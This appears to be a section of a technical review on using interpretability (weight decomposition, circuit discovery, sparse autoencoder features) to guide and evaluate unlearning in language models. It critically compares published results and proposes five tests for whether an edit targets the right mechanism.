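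Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts chosen by their effect on the output. Each part has the form $u v^\top$, as in a singular value decomposition, but the directions need not be at right angles and there can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. They train the parts to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. Removing the unneeded parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, must not change the output, and an adversary searches for combinations that do change it.

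They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Many of the parts had a recognisable role, and some of those in attention layers spanned several heads. To check their understanding, they changed one part by hand, and the model's emoticon predictions changed as they intended. Their account is still incomplete. After 20 steps of searching, the adversary could disturb the output only moderately, with a divergence of 0.83, but after 320 steps the divergence was 40.2. Parts the method had classed as unnecessary could therefore still matter a great deal in rare combinations.

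A further problem with larger models is that a matrix can be split in many ways. For example, a matrix that doubles every input splits equally well along any two directions at right angles. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) narrow the choice by requiring each part to read or write features found in the model's internal states. This allowed them to apply the method to Qwen3-8B, a model more than 100 times the size of the one Bushnaq's group decomposed. The result also depends on the feature dictionary, so it could miss whatever the dictionary lacks.

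Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing the weight change from fine-tuning, but leave this to future work. For unlearning, it could distinguish two kinds of edit that can't be told apart from outputs alone. If an edit had weakened an existing part that supplied Lena Orr's address, the decomposition would show that part shrinking. If the edit had instead added a new part that cancelled the address, the decomposition would show the old part still at full strength alongside the new one.

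## Edits guided by an account of the mechanism

Researchers can also use an account of how a model produces an answer to choose which weights to edit. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing did not help with this, but causal tracing measures only how strongly each part of a network affects the final answer. Other studies chose edits using a fuller description of what the parts do, then tested whether those edits worked better.

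### Looking up a fact and passing it on

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) divides factual recall into two stages. In the first, called fact lookup, the model reads an athlete's name, and earlier feed-forward layers add the athlete's sport to the model's state at that name. In the second, called extraction, later attention heads and feed-forward layers carry the sport to the end of the prompt and turn it into the next word.

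They expected edits to the lookup layers to be more robust, because different components can extract the same fact. For example, the lookup layers might add "basketball" to the state at a player's name. One later component might then use it to finish the sentence "He plays the sport of", and another might use it to pick an option in a multiple-choice question. Breaking only the sentence-finishing component leaves the multiple-choice answer intact, whereas editing the lookup layers keeps the sport out of the state, so neither component can use it. Methods that rank components by their effect on the output tend to select those in the extraction stage, where the effect is most direct.

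To find the lookup layers, Guo's group trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the sport from the model's state after each layer. Its accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B. General facts don't fall into a few categories that a probe can learn. For those, the group first found the components that affected the output directly, then looked for feed-forward layers that affected it through those components.

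In one experiment, they tried to make the models forget the sport of every basketball player. Each version trained a different part of the network with the same kind of loss. The lookup, causal tracing, attribution patching and random sites all had the same number of weights. (Attribution patching is a fast approximation to causal tracing.)

| Weights trained | Forgotten sport given, sentence, % | Forgotten sport given, multiple choice, % | Retained athletes correct, % | MMLU, % |
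|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

The lookup edit did far better on multiple choice than the edits chosen by effect on the output, but only somewhat better than training the whole model. The random edit is a poor control here because it hardly removed anything even in the original format. It used the learning rate tuned for causal tracing, and Lee and colleagues found that random sites can need a much higher rate. The task also has an easy shortcut, because every forgotten answer is "basketball" and a model can do well by avoiding that word. This may be why the lookup edit scored below the 25 per cent expected from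 guessing.

A second experiment removed the shortcut by giving 16 or 64 individual athletes a new sport. In the sentence format used for training, edits at all the sites did about equally well, which fits Lee's finding that location makes little difference to the immediate balance of forgetting and retention. In multiple choice, the lookup edit produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the alternatives. It also did better there than edits at random sites, and again on general facts.

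The relearning results support the theory less. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63 per cent of the forgotten information returned after edits chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after lookup edits. But they describe the random and whole-model edits as "competitive" on this test. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that causal tracing chose a bad site than that the lookup layers were an especially good one. On general facts, no more than 7 per cent returned after any edit, so the test could not distinguish between the sites.

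The group also applied probes to the edited models. The probes could still recover the original sport almost perfectly from early layers after edits guided by effect on the output, and they recovered it least after lookup edits. This confirms that the lookup edits changed what the researchers intended to change, but it isn't independent evidence that they had found the right site, because they had used probes to choose the lookup layers for these facts.

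Another experiment suggests that unguided edits fall most heavily on the parts of a network that express an answer. The researchers trained a mask that deleted about six million weights to change a set of general facts. When the mask was free to delete weights anywhere in the network, it removed 1.3 per cent of those in the extraction heads and only 0.1 per cent of those in the lookup layers.

### What a circuit is and how to find one

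Guo's group identified the stages partly by hand, and circuit discovery automates much of that work. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that reproduces most of a model's behaviour on one task. The components are usually whole feed-forward layers and the separate matrices inside attention heads. A connection runs from one component to another that uses its output.

The search normally starts from two prompts that differ in one respect. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, give the example of a sentence about a cat with "is" in one version and "are" in the other. Running the model on both gives each component two outputs, $a_{\text{clean}}$ and $a_{\text{patch}}$. One then runs the clean prompt with a single output swapped and measures the change in some score $M$, such as the probability of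 the right answer:

$$\text{effect}(a)=M(x_{\text{clean}}\mid a=a_{\text{patch}})-M(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Even a model with one billion weights has hundreds of thousands of connections, so testing each one separately is slow. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of a connection from component $u$ to component $v$ with a gradient instead:

$$\text{effect}(u\to v)\approx \Delta a_u\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_v},$$

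where $\Delta a_u$ is the difference between the two outputs of $u$. If swapping changes the output by 2 and the score falls by 0.1 for each unit, the estimated effect is −0.2. A refined version averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, much as Dai's attribution method does for single neurons. The circuit consists of the connections with the largest effects.

Like ablating one neuron at a time, this search can overlook two components that back each other up. The reverse search, which causal tracing also uses, starts from the corrupted run and restores one component at a time. It finds both components, because restoring either one brings the answer back. If the model needs both components, only the first search finds them, because corrupting either one destroys the answer but restoring only one doesn't recover it. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the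 results of both searches to tell whether components work as alternatives (an OR gate) or only together (an AND gate).

### Separating what to forget from what to protect

*CLUE* finds one circuit for the forget set and another for the retain set, then turns both into logical formulas. A solver searches for a way to label each component "keep" or "edit" that breaks the forget circuit and leaves the retain circuit working.

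Suppose either component A or component B is enough to produce the unwanted behaviour, while the behaviour to protect needs both B and C. Breaking the unwanted behaviour requires editing both A and B, but editing B would also damage the protected behaviour. So A is safe to edit and C should stay as it is. The paper calls A a "forget neuron" and B a "conflict neuron", although its units are components such as whole feed-forward layers, which are far larger than single neurons.

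Training then has two stages. The first changes only the forget components, using the forget loss alone. The second changes the conflict components, using the forget and retain losses together. In the main experiments, the forget loss trains the model to refuse.

The researchers tried this on Zephyr-7B with WMDP's biology questions. They used four narrow retain sets in turn, each covering one task: resolving pronouns, judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, or evaluating logical expressions. The table averages their results over the four sets.

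| Method | Weights changed, % | Hazardous questions, % correct | Retained task, % correct | Other tasks, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 64.5 | 67.9 | 62.4 |
| NPO | 100 | 40.3 | 26.5 | 37.9 |
| Refusal training, whole model | 100 | 38.4 | 39.3 | 38.3 |
| DEPN | 77 | 38.7 | 59.3 | 45.1 |
| WAGLE | 90 | 38.8 | 63.7 | 45.5 |
| CLUE | 56 | 36.8 | 72.9 | 47.6 |

CLUE did best in every column, but accuracy on tasks outside the retain set still fell by about 15 points, which is a serious problem. After cybersecurity unlearning with sentiment as the retained task, MMLU accuracy was 23.9 per cent, about the level of guessing. RMU, which the comparison leaves out, had lowered the same model's biology accuracy further with only a small loss on MMLU. CLUE's high score on the retained task comes partly from training on it, since accuracy on the pronoun task rose from 72.9 to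 99.5 per cent.

Much of the wider damage probably comes from the narrow retain sets, because a circuit for judging sentiment includes only what that task needs. When Chen and colleagues combined several tasks, general ability improved but forgetting weakened. With seven tasks, general ability matched the level they got using MMLU as the retain set. With MMLU as the retain set, CLUE caused more forgetting than WAGLE and preserved nearly as much.

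Their ablations, done on cybersecurity with sentiment as the retained task, support dividing the work between the two stages. Skipping the first stage reduced forgetting by 4.5 points, and letting the second stage change every weight reduced accuracy on the retained task by 26.4 points. But they never replaced the chosen components with an equal number of random ones, so some of the protection may come from changing fewer weights. They varied the share of weights changed from 10 to 90 per cent, and CLUE outperformed the other localisation methods throughout.

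They didn't run a relearning or compression test either. Since the forget loss trains the model to refuse, the hazardous knowledge could easily have survived. Their tests of word overlap and membership inference don't rule this out.

### Predicting which examples will resist

Circuits might also help a developer to judge in advance how hard a request will be. Cheng and colleagues repeatedly unlearned examples from TOFU to find a small group that was consistently easy to forget and another that was consistently hard. They extracted a reference circuit for each group from the original model. For any other example, they then measured how closely its circuit resembled the easy reference ($s_E$) and the hard one ($s_H$):

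$$\text{difficulty}=\frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}.$$

With similarities of 0.8 and 0.4, the difficulty is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25, which is fairly easy. The researchers used the score to build easy and hard forget sets, then ran four unlearning methods on each with unchanged settings. The table gives 100 minus the word overlap with the original answers, so a higher number means more forgetting.

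| Method | Easy set | Default set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 50.4 | 43.4 | 33.2 |
| NPO | 57.9 | 54.0 | 35.7 |
| SimNPO | 67.3 | 65.5 | 47.9 |
| UNDIAL | 68.6 | 68.3 | 57.9 |

The hard sets were harder to unlearn with every method, and unlearning them left accuracy on retained questions an average of 2.4 points lower than unlearning the default set did. The score barely correlated with text length, and it was fairly stable when the researchers built the references with a different unlearning loss (correlation 0.76).

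Easy examples relied more on connections near the input. For instance, the connection from feed-forward layer 2 to layer 6 occurred in 47 per cent of easy circuits and 23 per cent of hard ones. Hard examples relied more on connections near the output, such as the one from layer 9 directly to the word scores, which occurred in 36 per cent of hard circuits and 20 per cent of easy ones. The connections that the paper lists as "unique" to one group occur in both, at different rates.

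The "hard" examples may not resist unlearning as much as the researchers think. Some answers may share many words with what even a retrained reference model would say. The word "genre" appeared 45 times in the hard group and 28 times in the easy group, and a writer's genre may be fairly easy to guess. Scoring both groups on a retrained reference model would show how much of the difference is real resistance to unlearning. The study also has no relearning test, so an "easy" example may only be easy to suppress.

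### Maps that go out of date

The four researchers who developed CLUE later co-wrote *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which questions whether a circuit found before training can guide changes that will alter the circuit itself. CLUE's own results had given some reason for doubt. When they repeated the search after biology unlearning, with sentiment as the retained task, the share of components in conflict had fallen from 44 to 31 per cent.

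The new study tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B through ten passes of fine-tuning. It measured change in a circuit by adding up how much the effect of every connection had changed. The circuits changed substantially, even for examples that the model already answered perfectly. Attention components changed more than feed-forward ones.

The researchers then compared three ways of fine-tuning Mistral-7B on arithmetic while preserving its ability to answer science questions. One changed all the weights, one changed 800 components from the circuit, and one changed 800 random components with the same mix of attention and feed-forward parts. Both restricted versions did better than full training, but changing the circuit was not substantially better than changing random components. The paper reports an advantage for larger circuits, but the best results required changing nearly 80 per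 cent of the model's components, so the edit was hardly localised.

They also tested unlearning on one task that depends mainly on facts and one that depends mainly on attention. The attention task, called induction, is to continue a pattern that has already occurred, such as completing "Petunia Durs" with "ley" after reading "Vernon Dursley".

| Components trained | Hazardous biology, % correct | Science questions kept, % correct | Induction, % correct | Science questions kept, % correct |
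|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.5 | 46.7 | 12.7 | 32.4 |
| Random | 28.4 | 44.1 | 4.8 | 35.9 |
| From the circuit | 26.4 | 45.7 | 4.5 | 36.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that localisation seems to work in unlearning because researchers usually test it on factual knowledge, which sits mostly in the slower-moving feed-forward layers. The table supports this only weakly. Editing the circuit instead of a random choice increased forgetting by 2.0 points on biology and 0.3 on induction, but the random edit had already removed nearly everything on induction, which left little room for improvement. Two tasks also can't establish a general difference between facts and skills.

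As a remedy, the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, found the circuit in the result, then returned to the original weights and trained only the components in that later circuit. On arithmetic, this improved both the new skill and the retained one. The demonstration is useful, but the method requires the full training run that localisation was supposed to replace, and the researchers did not try it on unlearning. They suggest that gradients might predict the later circuit with less computation. Circuits found with edge attribution patching did change less during arithmetic training than those found by two other methods, though final accuracy was about the same.

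An outdated account of which components a model uses may matter less for deletion than for learning. A developer who deletes a fact needs to know where it is now, while one who teaches a model arithmetic needs to know which components will carry the skill after training, and freezing those components hinders learning. The problem for unlearning arises later, if further training gives the fact a new route to the output or makes an edited component important for something else.

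### Turning off learned features

Circuits made of whole layers are too coarse to separate related facts. The features learned by a sparse autoencoder are smaller units. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models by changing such features while the models ran.

They kept only questions that the model answered correctly with the four options in all 24 possible orders, to rule out lucky guesses. For one of the models, this left 172 of 1,273 questions. One feature was active on text about natural selection and adaptation, and on the right answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. When they set the feature to zero, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. When they forced it to about −20 wherever it was active, the model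 switched to a wrong answer with equal confidence. Performance on unrelated questions fell only when they pushed the feature beyond −30.

Setting the feature to zero removes it, so the failure at zero suggests that the fact did not depend on this feature alone. The strongly negative value adds a large vector to the state, which may suppress the fact without removing it.

Farrell and colleagues tested this possibility using the ten features that best distinguished hazardous text from ordinary text. They used those features to determine when to intervene but pushed the model's state in random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, this produced much less forgetting and more damage to general abilities, so the direction of the features mattered. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well, so its features seem to have served only to detect the topic.

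Changing 10 or 20 features at once in Gemma 2 2B removed about as much knowledge as RMU did. It hurt performance more on unrelated multiple-choice questions in history, geography, computer science and human ageing, but raised prediction error on web text less. The weights stayed the same, so anyone who has them can run the model without the intervention and recover the knowledge.

Using an autoencoder with more features can make the intervention more selective. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, trained autoencoders with about 4,000 to 64,000 features on models that had learned about TOFU's invented authors. They turned down the features most specific to one author and divided the increase in prediction error on that author by the increase on retained authors. Going from the smallest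 to the largest autoencoder raised this ratio from 3.1 to 6.1 in a Llama model with one billion weights and from 1.1 to 5.5 in GPT-2 Large. In GPT-2 Small, the ratio fell slightly, from 2.3 to 2.0.

A ratio of 6 still means some damage to the model's knowledge of the authors it should remember. The ratio also doesn't measure how much the model forgot, because error increases of 0.006 and 0.001 give the same ratio as increases of 0.6 and 0.1. No layer was consistently best across models, so users of the method have to search for one. Hatua and colleagues also changed the model only while it was running, but they cite work from 2025 that uses autoencoder features to guide permanent weight changes.

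### Five tests for an account of the mechanism

An account of the mechanism should pass five tests before a developer trusts an edit because of it.

| Test | Guo and colleagues, lookup layers | *CLUE* | Farrell and colleagues, features | *Navigating by Old Maps*, circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site beats a random site of equal size | Yes on multiple choice, unclear on relearning | Not tested | Directions beat random ones in one model of two | Slightly on biology, no clear advantage on arithmetic |
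| No other route carries the content | Partly tested, with good results on multiple choice | Not tested after the edit | Failed, since setting a feature to zero did nothing | Not tested |
| The account predicts side effects in advance | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| The method finds planted knowledge | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| The account holds after later training | Brief relearning only | Not tested, but components changed roles during unlearning | Not tested | Failed, most clearly for attention |

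Comparing against an edit at a random site matters because such an edit did as well as one at the true site in Lee's experiments on planted facts. A fair comparison gives the random edit its own learning rate, so that both edits cause equal forgetting in the original format before the harder comparisons.

Evaluators need several question formats and a controlled relearning test to rule out other routes to the knowledge. Guo's group came closest to this. *CLUE* looks for alternative routes when it maps the circuit, but a search on the original model can miss a backup route that becomes active only after the edit.

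Predicting an edit's side effects is a demanding test of understanding, because a developer who knows what a component does should be able to name the abilities that editing it will harm. Kassem's MNEME tried to predict side effects from the changes inside a model that had already gone through unlearning. Cheng and colleagues come closer to forecasting them before the edit. Their score predicts which forget sets will cause more loss overall, but it doesn't identify the abilities at risk.

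Testing a method on planted knowledge would show whether it finds where the knowledge is stored or only a place where edits happen to work. LACUNA's scattered sites do not suit methods that select whole layers. Deeb and Roger's models would suit those methods better, because the invented birthdays were trained into only the first half of the layers, so a method that located them in the second half would clearly have failed.

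Developers often fine-tune models again after unlearning, so an account of the mechanism also has to hold after later training. The unlearning produced by Sadhu's MANSU persisted after compression, but the main experiments did not test relearning. Guo's relearning test ran for only 20 steps. A stronger test would be to fine-tune the edited model at length on unrelated material, map the mechanism again and check whether any new pathway produces the deleted content.
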